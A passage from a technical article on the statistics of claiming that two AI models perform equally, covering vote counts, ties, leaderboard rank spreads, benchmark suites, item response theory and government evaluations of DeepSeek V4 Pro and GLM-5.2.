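If enough votes compare the two models directly, the evaluator can use those votes instead of the scores. Let w be model A's share of the n votes in which the voter chose a side. The standard error of w is √(w(1−w)/n), and the result supports parity if the 90% confidence interval for w lies inside a range such as 45% to 55%.

When votes split almost evenly, each vote has a variance of 0.25. If the true gap is zero, 80% power then requires n = 8.56 × 0.25 / m² votes, or about 2.14/m², where m is the permitted distance from 50%.

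| Margin in Elo points | Permitted win rate | Decisive votes needed between the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49.3% to 50.7% | 41,400 |
| 10 | 48.6% to 51.4% | 10,300 |
| 20 | 47.1% to 52.9% | 2,600 |
| 35 | 45% to 55% | 860 |
| 70 | 40% to 60% | 210 |

If the true gap between two models is 5 Elo points, showing that they are within 10 points of each other takes about 30,000 votes. A buyer who only needs to know that a cheaper model wins at least 45% of the time can use a non-inferiority test, which takes about 620 votes.

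If A and B never meet, and the scores of all their opponents are already precise, each needs about 20,700 decisive votes against those opponents to show parity within 10 points. The total of 41,400 is four times the number needed when A and B are compared directly, but these votes are also useful for every other comparison on the leaderboard.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, shows how often human evaluations fall short. He took the 34 pairs of models in a Chatbot Arena dataset that had at least 200 decisive votes and measured each pair's preference margin δ, the distance of the win rate from 50%. In six pairs, or 17.6%, δ was 0.10 or less. Detecting a difference at the 5% level with 90% power takes

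n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

decisive votes. The median margin among the six close pairs was 0.072, which requires about 500. Showing equivalence within the same distance, at the same power, takes about 2.71/m², so the two tasks cost nearly the same.

Six pairs is a small sample, and the models in the 34 pairs were unusually easy to tell apart. In half of the pairs, one model won more than 80% of the votes. Lee attributes this to selection, because lopsided pairs tended to collect more votes. Close pairs are presumably more common among rival models of the same generation. Lee found 14.2% of comparisons within the same range in a dataset of image preferences and 41% in one of coding preferences, but those comparisons needed only 10 decisive votes to be included, so their estimated margins are very noisy.

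Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate δ, then using the formula to see whether the full study is affordable. In his example, 50 votes give a win rate of 56%, so the study needs about 731. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%, so the study could need 70 votes or many thousands. An equivalence test doesn't have this problem because its sample size depends on the margin the evaluator chooses, and the evaluator only has to guess how far the true gap is from zero.

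### What to do with ties

Bakshi and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena votes ended in ties 35% of the time between unrelated models and 44% of the time between versions of the same model. An evaluator who needs 860 decisive votes between two versions therefore has to collect about 1,540 votes.

How ties are treated can also change the verdict. Suppose that of 1,000 people who compare A and B, 300 prefer A, 260 prefer B and 440 call it a tie.

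| Treatment of ties | A's share | 90% interval | Within 45% to 55%? | Implied gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 53.6% | 50.1% to 57.0% | Not shown | 25 |
| Count each as half a win | 52.0% | 50.1% to 53.9% | Yes | 14 |

Counting each tie as half a win for each model pulls model A's share of wins towards 50% and narrows the interval around it, which makes parity easier to show. Chatbot Arena has traditionally counted ties this way.

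A third approach keeps ties as a separate outcome. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli et al., 2024) describes two classic versions. In the Rao–Kupper model, a voter calls a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold. The Davidson model gives ties their own weight, and a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal. For a single pair, the Davidson model leaves the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged, so it also gives a 25-point gap in the example, but it predicts that 44% of votes will be ties. Ameli et al. found that a single tie parameter for all pairs fitted Chatbot Arena's ties poorly, with errors above 10%, and let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair.

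The right way to treat ties depends on the claim. Dropping them measures how often people who have a preference prefer A. Halving them suits a company that wants to know how a switch would affect all its users, including the many with no preference. An Elo margin has no fixed meaning until the evaluator specifies the treatment, because in the example a 20-point margin would contain the estimate with ties halved but exclude the one with ties dropped.

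Ties are most common between closely matched models, where parity claims are most likely. In Lee's data the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% among the close pairs. The 10th-percentile preference margin was 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with each tie counted as half a win for both models, and 0.093 with ties counted as losses for one fixed model of each pair. By his formula, detecting differences of these sizes takes about 150, 240, and 300 votes. (His appendix lists figures about a quarter higher.) So an evaluator who counts ties needs more votes to show that two models differ, and fewer to show that they are close.

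A tie may also mean that both answers were useless. *TextSeal* (2026) hides a detectable statistical signal, or watermark, in a model's text and uses human votes to check that readers do not mind the change. The check is a TOST with a 5% margin and a 90% interval, and the decisive votes split 50.9% to 49.1%. It counts "both good" and "both bad" votes together as ties, which is reasonable for a watermark because the same model wrote both texts. In a comparison of two different models, a large share of "both bad" votes would mean that the requests were too hard for either, which is poor evidence that the models are equally capable.

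### Rank spread as a parity standard

Leaderboards sort models by score, and readers want to know which neighbours they can treat as tied. Arena publishes a "raw rank", which is the model's place by score with no ties, and a "rank spread", which is the range of places the model could hold given everyone's confidence intervals. Arena defines the two ends as follows:

- The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower confidence limit is above this model's upper limit.
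- The worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of models whose upper confidence limit is above this model's lower limit.

It then says that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap." The spread sensibly describes how uncertain a rank is, but it fails as a standard for parity because overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal. Suppose one model scores 1500 and another 1509, each with a 95% interval of 5 points either way. The intervals overlap between 1504 and 1505, so the rank spreads overlap too. Yet if the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is 3.6 points and a difference test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

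Rank spreads can even overlap when the confidence intervals do not, if a third model is poorly measured.

| Model | 95% interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1510 to 1520 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1490 to 1500 | 2 to 3 |
| Newcomer | 1480 to 1530 | 1 to 3 |

A leads B by 20 points, more than five standard errors, but they are tied by Arena's definition because either could be second, depending on where the newcomer belongs. Without the newcomer, A would be first and B second.

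A shared rank also doesn't require the difference between models to fall within a set margin, so models with less data tie with more rivals. Suppose a leaderboard has a model every 4 points, each measured to within 5 points either way. A newcomer in the middle with about 1,160 decisive votes would have an interval of roughly 20 points either way, overlapping those of 12 rivals. After about 18,500 votes, its interval would shrink to 5 points either way and overlap those of only 4, even though none of the models had changed. A developer could therefore claim a tie for first place more easily before many votes had come in.

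The definition can also give equivalent models separate ranks. Two models 6 points apart, each measured to within 2 points, would have separate ranks if no other model were nearby. The 90% interval for their gap runs from 3.6 to 8.4 points, so they are equivalent at a margin of 10 points. Publishing the gap between two models with its own interval would be more useful than a shared rank, because each reader could compare that interval with a margin.

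### Near-copies

Developers most often claim parity between closely related models, such as a new version and the one it replaces, or a large model and a cheaper one from the same family. Bradley–Terry scores are least reliable for these pairs.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the one-score assumption on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of a win equal k times the score gap. Unrelated models have k = 1 by definition. If one score per model were enough, related models would also have k = 1. They dropped ties and found these values.

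| Relationship | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%. The direct gap is about 105 Elo points, and the implied gap is about 73.

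A likely explanation is that voters' tastes differ. Some may like short answers and others long ones, so when a terse model meets a wordy one, those tastes decide many of the votes and pull the result towards 50%, even if one model gives better answers. Two versions of the same model are about equally wordy, so this noise largely cancels, and the better version wins more often than its score suggests. The noise in the two versions' appeal is correlated. If unrelated models have uncorrelated noise, k = 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between versions. Bakshi and colleagues found that k rises with the similarity of two models' wording, which fits this account, but they say their data cannot establish the cause.

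The effect held up in most checks. Dropping each model's first four weeks, when the site shows new models unusually often, raised the figure for versions to 1.64, so the launch period did not cause the effect. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99. A newer dataset of about 136,000 votes gave 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from one developer, though the interval for each was wide. The treatment of ties mattered more. The figure for versions fell to 1.21 when a Davidson model handled ties and to 1.19 when ties counted as half-wins, because closely related models tie more often but also split votes more sharply when voters do choose.

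The bias favours whoever claims parity. Suppose the margin is a win rate of 45% to 55%, or about 35 Elo points, and a new version scores 30 points below the old one. The scores imply that the old version wins 54.3% of decisive votes, which is inside the margin. With k = 1.37, it wins 55.9%, which is outside. More votes against other opponents would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this with their fitted model, assuming that a new version receives n decisive votes and that the evaluator wants to estimate its win rate against its predecessor. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

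| Decisive votes | Votes against other models, plain scores | Same votes, corrected with the true k | Direct votes against the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The error in the second column never falls much below 2.5 points, which is half of a 5-point margin and larger than a 10-Elo margin.

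Correcting the scores avoids collecting new votes, but it requires the true k, which in practice nobody knows for a new pair. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated the multipliers on old data and applied them to newer models, they could not establish that predictions of head-to-head results improved, and in several settings the correction overshot. Direct votes between two versions require no assumption about k, and each gives about 1.9 times (1.37²) as much information about the score gap as a vote against an equally strong unrelated model.

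Scores remain the right measure for some claims, such as a developer's claim that a new version does as well as the old one against competitors, because votes against competitors are the relevant evidence. The correction also barely changes the leaderboard, where about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, and no model moved by more than three places. But a user who will replace the old version with the new one needs to know the direct win rate.

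### How few votes can change the leader

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, asked how many votes must change to alter a ranking. They estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, changed the most influential votes first and then refitted all the scores. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes on 64 models, reversing 3 votes or deleting 5 put a different model on top. Changing the top model took 25 reversals out of 29,849 votes in an Arena for models that process images, and 46 out of 3,355 (1.4%) in MT-Bench, a smaller set of votes on fixed questions.

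These are worst cases, because an algorithm chose which votes to change. Random changes of the same size hardly moved the overall ranking. But with 57,477 votes shared among 64 models, the average model has about 1,800, and its score is uncertain by at least 16 points either way. One reversed vote typically shifts the gap between two scores by less than a point, so a first-place lead that 3 reversals can overturn is probably only a few points. That is much too small to show that one model is better, and the scores are also too uncertain to show that the two models are within 10 points of each other.

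Requiring a statistically significant lead makes manipulation harder but doesn't prevent it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to push a lower-ranked model so far above its neighbour that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply overtaking the neighbour, but 12 reversed votes were enough between ranks 22 and 23 in the Chatbot Arena data.

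An equivalence verdict is fragile when the confidence interval ends close to the equivalence margin. Suppose two models count as equivalent if the 90% interval for A's win rate lies between 45% and 55%. If A wins 522 of 1,000 decisive votes, the interval's upper end is 54.8% and the models pass. Switching 3 votes from B to A raises the upper end to 55.1%, and they fail. If A had won 500 votes, it would take 25 switches to fail. Without collecting more data, an evaluator can report alongside the verdict how many switched votes would reverse it.

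A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Removing one influential model and all its votes, 6.2% of the Chatbot Arena dataset, changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models, one of them by 10 places. This can happen when a site retires an old model. Developers also distort the rankings when they privately test several variants before a launch. The direct win rate between two models does not change when a third model is removed.

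### Preference and capability

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred for one request. Voters may miss a wrong dosage or a false citation, and they may prefer a well-formatted answer to a correct one. Chatbot Arena offers a "style control" that adjusts scores for length and formatting, but it does not measure whether an answer is correct.

Preference votes can reflect more than correctness even when voters can check the output. In the coding dataset that Lee examined, voters could run the programs before choosing, but 41% of the pairs were still close, more than in ordinary chat. Lee suggests that people also weigh readability, efficiency and the look of the interface. Two coding models could therefore tie because their programs work equally well, or because one model's programs fail more often but look better when they work.

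*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces voters with software tests. One AI agent adds a feature to a real program and hides a bug in it, and a second agent reviews the code without knowing it contains a bug. The reviewer wins the turn only if its version passes every test, including secret ones that detect the bug. The agents then swap roles. Minn and colleagues built this arena partly because judges' preferences are noisy and differ from correctness.

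Even when tests replace votes, a single score still combines several abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 took part twice, with different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands). As a reviewer, it won 88.7% of turns with the first harness and 87.3% with the second. As the author of hidden bugs, it won 27.3% and 7.3%. Its Bradley–Terry ratings, in log-odds, were +2.46 and −1.41. Someone who wants an agent to review code would find the two setups nearly interchangeable, although their ratings are far apart.

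Equal votes also don't show that two models match on qualities that appear only across many answers. *TextSeal*'s watermark makes a model's answers to the same request more alike. A reader who sees one answer cannot notice this, so a preference test can show parity while someone who asks for twenty ideas gets fewer distinct ones. A voter also cannot tell from one good answer how often the model would give a bad one. The votes cover only the requests that visitors happened to send, a mix that changes over time and may be very different from a buyer's own work.

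## Combining several benchmarks into one verdict

Developers usually compare a new model with its rivals on ten or twenty benchmarks and then sum up the results in one word, such as "comparable". For a set of benchmarks, called a suite, that word can have three meanings:

- Average parity means that the models' average scores across the suite differ by less than the margin.
- Every-benchmark parity means that the gap is inside the margin on each benchmark separately.
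- Ability parity means that a statistical model, fitted to all the answers, assigns the two AI models nearly the same underlying ability.

Each needs its own test, and the same pair of models can pass one and fail another.

### Average parity

If Δ_k is the gap on benchmark k and w_k is that benchmark's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the average gap is Σ w_k Δ_k. When the benchmarks contain different questions, their sampling errors are independent, so the standard error follows from

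SE² = Σ w_k² SE_k².

The evaluator then applies the interval rule to the average gap, exactly as for a single benchmark.

An average can hide large differences that cancel out. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's V4 Pro with other leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On the 20 benchmarks that score both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 out of 100, V4 Pro's average is 1.0 point higher. But it leads by 14.5 points on a set of olympiad mathematics questions and trails by 9.7 points on questions about very long documents. The gap is within 2 points on only 8 of the 20.

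A different suite gives a different average for the same two models. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its own evaluation of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains, with these percentages of tasks solved.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 32 | 71 |
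| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | – | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 99 |

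V4 Pro is 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 if each benchmark counts equally and 7.7 points behind if each domain counts equally. CAISI weights domains equally when it estimates ability. With equal domain weights, ARC-AGI-2 makes up a fifth of the total because it is the only benchmark in its domain, while each mathematics benchmark makes up a fifteenth.

The weights also affect how precise the average is. Suppose a suite has nine benchmarks of 5,000 questions and one of 30, the models disagree on 11% of questions, and every benchmark counts equally. The 30-question benchmark then contributes about 95% of the variance of the average gap. Weighting every question equally solves this problem but lets the largest benchmark dominate the average. In the six-benchmark suite that Kübler and colleagues used to test compressed models, nearly half of the 25,282 questions come from MMLU-Pro.

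A buyer can base the weights on how much of its work resembles each benchmark, since no statistical test can determine them. It should fix both the weights and the margin before seeing any scores. A developer that chooses the weights afterwards can often find a set under which its model ties with a stronger one.

### Every-benchmark parity

To show parity on every benchmark, the evaluator runs an equivalence test on each one and claims parity only if all of them pass. Because every test must pass, each can stay at the 5% level, like the two one-sided tests in TOST.

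Requiring a pass on every benchmark reduces power. If two models are equal and each of ten independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. An 80% chance of passing all ten requires about 98% power on each benchmark. The table gives the number of questions this takes with a 2-point margin and an 11% discordance rate.

| Benchmarks | Chance that all pass at 80% power each | Power each needs for 80% overall | Questions per benchmark |
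|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 2,360 |
| 3 | 51% | 93% | 3,270 |
| 5 | 33% | 96% | 3,690 |
| 10 | 11% | 98% | 4,260 |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | 4,820 |

Showing parity on each of ten benchmarks takes about 42,600 questions in total, while showing average parity across them, weighted equally, takes about 2,360, or 236 from each.

Evaluators can rarely add questions to an existing benchmark, so the smallest one often determines whether a model passes. Kübler and colleagues' suite has 541 questions from IFEval, a test of following instructions, and at least 756 from each of the other five benchmarks. A compressed model that is exactly as accurate as its original, and disagrees with it at the rates Singh found typical of newer compression methods, would pass at a 2-point margin on IFEval about 31% of the time and on all six benchmarks about 21% of the time.

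Claims that two unrelated models are equivalent are usually false as well as hard to prove. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, for example, are good at different things, and testing them on more questions would make the differences clearer.

### An average test with a limit on single losses

A compromise is to require parity on average and set a wider limit on the loss on any one benchmark. For example, an evaluator might require the average gap to be within 2 points and rule out a loss of 5 points or more on any benchmark. Both conditions must hold, so each test can again use the 5% level.

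Two equally capable models are much more likely to pass this rule than to show parity on every benchmark. With ten benchmarks of 1,000 questions each and an 11% discordance rate, they would meet both conditions about 99% of the time. They would almost never pass all ten equivalence tests with a 2-point margin, because they would have only a 21% chance of passing each one.

The rule still detects losses that an average hides. In DeepSeek's comparison, V4 Pro would fail against Opus 4.6 because it scored more than 9 points lower on both long-document benchmarks. A buyer who never works with long documents could drop those benchmarks, but should do so before the test. With enough questions, a model could still pass if it were 4 points worse on half of the benchmarks and 4 points better on the other half.

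### Three ways to look for a loss

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed three tests of whether a compressed or otherwise altered model has become worse on any benchmark in a suite. The null hypothesis for all three is that the altered model is exactly as accurate as the original on every benchmark.

- The pooled test combines the questions from all the benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the total, so larger benchmarks count for more.
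- The max drop test measures each benchmark's loss in standard errors, takes the largest, and uses simulated coin tosses to work out how often chance alone would produce one that large.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value p_k for each benchmark and adds up −2 ln(p_k). If nothing has changed, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are benchmarks.

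In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test was most powerful when the model had become slightly worse on all of them. Max drop was most powerful when only one benchmark was affected, and Fisher's method fell between them. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time, though the rate in their simulations was usually lower.

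On real models, the tests detected a loss of only 0.3 points in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. They flagged none of four further runs of Llama 3.1 8B (one exact repeat and three on different hardware or software), although 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers in each run switched between right and wrong.

The verdict on another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 8 bits, depends on the test. Its average accuracy fell by 0.11 points, and the pooled test did not detect a difference (p = 0.21). Max drop and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.01, largely because of GPQA, where the copy missed 17 questions that the original got right and got 4 right that the original missed.

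Kübler and colleagues' tests do not establish parity, but their published counts are enough to run equivalence tests. The 90% interval for the average loss runs from −0.1 to 0.3 points, so the copy is equivalent on average at a margin of half a point. At a margin of 2 points, it also passes on five of the six benchmarks, including GPQA, where the loss is real but small. It fails on IFEval, which has so few questions that the interval runs from −1.5 to 3.0 points. The copy is therefore significantly worse on at least one benchmark, equivalent on average, and not shown to be equivalent on every benchmark.

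### Estimating an underlying ability

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing, where students may sit different exams and examiners want to put them all on one scale. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. AI evaluators treat models as the students. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, model i answers question j correctly with probability

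p_ij = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)),

where θ_i is the model's ability and δ_j is the question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded answers. This is close to the Bradley–Terry method for votes, with each question playing the part of an opponent.

IRT has two advantages over an average of scores. It can compare models that took different tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. It also accounts for difficulty, so a point gained near 97% accuracy counts for more than a point gained near 50%. The difficulty estimates can also be used to check a benchmark's own labels. NIST fitted a related statistical model to results from 22 AI models and found that GPQA's difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' estimated difficulty for the AI models.

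The one-parameter model assumes that every question tests the same ability. If Opus 4.6 has more of it than V4 Pro, Opus 4.6 should be more likely to answer each question correctly and have a higher expected score on every benchmark. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. Those leads are 1 to 5 points on small sets of questions, so they may be due to chance, but specialised skill would produce the same pattern.

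Researchers disagree about how realistic it is to assume a single ability. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one ability may be enough for language models because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence of two distinct abilities within planning tasks alone. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes a multidimensional version of IRT that gives each AI model several abilities and each question a set of weights for them.

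An evaluator can check whether a version with one ability or several fits better. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, fits both kinds to 80% of the answers and compares how well they predict the other 20%. It also compares models from different groups that have the same estimated ability. If a question measures only that ability, a model's group should not affect its chance of passing when ability is the same.

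### CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used the one-parameter model for its overall comparison and reports ability on an Elo-like scale, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro's ability was 800 ± 28 (95% confidence interval). The table gives the gaps between V4 Pro and the other three models, with 90% intervals that assume independent errors.

| Model | Estimated ability | V4 Pro's lead | 90% interval |
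|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | −460 | −493 to −427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | −199 | −232 to −166 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | +51 | +6 to +96 |

V4 Pro is clearly behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 on this scale, but the comparison with GPT-5.4 mini is less clear. CAISI calls those two scores "similar". Dividing each 95% range by 1.96 gives standard errors of 14.3 and 23.5, so the standard error of the gap is √(14.3² + 23.5²), or 27.5 points. An ordinary difference test gives p = 0.06, just short of significance.

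The data do not support parity either, at a margin of 50 points. CAISI set no margin, but a gap of that size would mean that one model solves 57% of the tasks that the other has an even chance of solving. The observed gap is 51 points, so the equivalence test fails (p = 0.51). It would pass only with a margin above 96 points, and at a 96-point gap the stronger model would solve 63% of such tasks.

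The errors are probably not independent, because both models answered many of the same questions and share difficulty estimates. If their correlation were 0.3, the interval would narrow to 12 to 90 points. The difference would then be significant (p = 0.03), and the models would still fail the parity test at 50 points. The data are also incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because its run had technical problems, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the cybersecurity benchmark and used IRT to fill in the rest.

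CAISI used the models' similar capability as a basis for comparing their prices. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison is fair for a buyer thinking of switching to V4 Pro, because the interval rules out any loss of ability. But a buyer switching the other way could get a model up to 96 points worse.

DeepSeek's own account is more modest than CAISI's summary of it. CAISI says that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the model "comparable to GPT-5.4" in coding competitions, where it estimates ratings of 3206 and 3168 for the two models from 14 contests, without an interval or a margin. But it says that V4 Pro trails the best models in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months and is slightly worse than leading closed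 models at agent tasks. CAISI estimates the overall lag at 8 months.

### What "similar" meant for GLM-5.2

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* described another Chinese model's overall capabilities as "similar" to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. It supported this with a chart of estimated abilities with 95% error bars, but gave no equivalence margin, no interval for the gap between the two models, and no ability score for either.

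The standard was probably closeness on the chart, perhaps with overlapping error bars. Overlapping error bars are a poor standard for parity, for the same reasons as overlapping rank spreads on Arena.

CAISI also calls GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges, with a standard error of 2.9 points, while Opus 4.6 solved 46% in CAISI's May evaluation. If the Opus 4.6 score has about the same standard error, the 90% interval for its lead runs from roughly 0 to 13 points. CAISI's cybersecurity estimate also draws on other benchmarks, so this gap alone does not refute the claim, but readers cannot tell how large a gap CAISI would still have called similar.

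### Objections to CAISI's suite

Much of the criticism of the May evaluation concerns the choice of benchmarks. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute V4 Pro's large deficit to CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. They point out that CAISI extrapolated the CTF-Archive-Diamond score from a subset, keeps PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Removing these three benchmarks moves V4 Pro's equally weighted average from 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6 to 0.7 points ahead, which supports their claim about how much the three matter. If the five domains are weighted equally instead, the three benchmarks carry half of the total weight.

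Because developers can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, CAISI included two that it describes as held-out and uncontaminated: PortBench and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. It also says that it committed to the benchmark suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This protects against the most obvious kind of bias, though outsiders would find the commitment easier to trust if CAISI published its list and weights before testing.

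Keeping questions secret also means that nobody outside CAISI can check the PortBench answers or run a paired comparison on them. V4 Pro's weakness on the two held-out benchmarks is consistent with contamination of the public ones, but it could also mean that V4 Pro is worse at rewriting software and solving abstract puzzles. The two suites' results differ less on the benchmarks they share. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek and CAISI both put V4 Pro about a point behind Opus 4.6. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's gap is 0.2 points and CAISI's is 5.

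Other indexes give different lags. Brand and Lambert cite one from the research group Epoch AI, also based on IRT, in which the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly 3 to 7 months since early 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index for cybersecurity alone. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites another index that shows a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A US agency does have an interest in the comparison, but relying on three benchmarks would be a problem whoever ran the test. CAISI's ±28 points cannot include uncertainty from the choice of suite. Brand and Lambert also object to the simple agent software that both CAISI and Epoch use, which may hold some models back.

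A single number also hides where the models differ, as Lambert (2026) argues about composite indexes in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking listed eight benchmarks separately and gave no overall score. Kimi K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, 33.5 points behind on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and 1.3 points ahead on one of the mathematics tests. A buyer could see that the two models were close on exam knowledge and far apart on hacking tasks. An ability score would have merged these differences into one gap.

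## Many models, repeated looks and chains of parity claims

An equivalence test limits the chance of a false parity claim to 5% for one comparison made once. A leaderboard of twenty models has 190 possible pairs, its operators check the standings as results come in, and developers choose which of their models to list. Developers also compare each new version with the one it replaces. All of these can raise the rate of false claims above 5%, even when every individual test is sound.

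### When many comparisons need a correction

An evaluator who runs many tests and announces whichever pairs pass needs to correct for multiple testing, because each test is another chance to announce something false. No correction is necessary if the claim requires every test to pass, as a claim of parity on every benchmark does.

Suppose an evaluator tests 190 compressed models, each against its own original, with a 2-point margin and a 5% significance level. If every true gap is exactly 2 points, all 190 parity claims would be false, but about 9.5 (190 × 0.05) would pass. Comparing 20 models with one another also gives 190 pairs, but their gaps cannot all be exactly 2 points, because three models on one scale cannot all be 2 points apart. In the worst arrangement, ten models are 2 points better than the other ten, so 100 pairs are at the margin and about 5 false claims pass.

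The usual remedy limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim in the whole set of tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, k. Sture Holm's procedure, published in 1979, gives the same protection and never passes fewer claims than Bonferroni. The evaluator sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. The first claim whose p-value is above its threshold fails, and so do all later ones.

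Here a company compares five cheaper models with the one it uses now.

| Cheaper model | TOST p-value | Holm threshold | Parity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | Passes |
| W | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Passes |
| X | 0.021 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Fails |
| Y | 0.024 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | Fails, because X failed |
| Z | 0.180 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | Fails, because X failed |

Four models would pass without a correction, two pass with Holm's, and only V passes with Bonferroni's. To see why Holm's procedure works, suppose that three of the five claims are false. When the first false claim is tested, all three are still on the list, so its threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 0.05/3, or 5%. This holds no matter how the tests are related, which is important because comparisons on a leaderboard share models and questions.

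Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions needed to show parity. At a 2-point margin and an 11% discordance rate, showing parity for one pair of equal models takes about 2,360 questions. With a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs among 20 models, it takes about 6,200. An evaluator who cares only about how one model compares with the other 19 needs about 4,560, but has to choose that smaller set of comparisons before seeing the data.

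Kotawala applied multiple-comparison corrections to difference tests on two leaderboards. For the 40 comparisons on the older Open LLM Leaderboard, the Bonferroni correction multiplied the number of questions each pair needed by 2.11. This raised the number of unresolved pairs, those with too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size, from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, the same four of nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved with and without correction, even when the correction covered all 45 pairs among the top ten models.

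Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a difference test less likely to find a difference. A leaderboard that counts every non-significant pair as tied will therefore show more ties as it adds models, even if no gap between models has shrunk. Correcting an equivalence test instead reduces the number of pairs that pass as equivalent.

### Confidence sets for ranks and for the best models

People who consult a leaderboard often want a ranking instead of a list of pairs. A confidence set for a model's rank gives every place it could plausibly hold. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build one from pairwise tests:

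1. Test whether each other model is better than this one, with Holm's correction at the 2.5% level. The best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that pass.
2. Test whether this model is better than each of the others, again with Holm's correction at 2.5%. The worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it beats.

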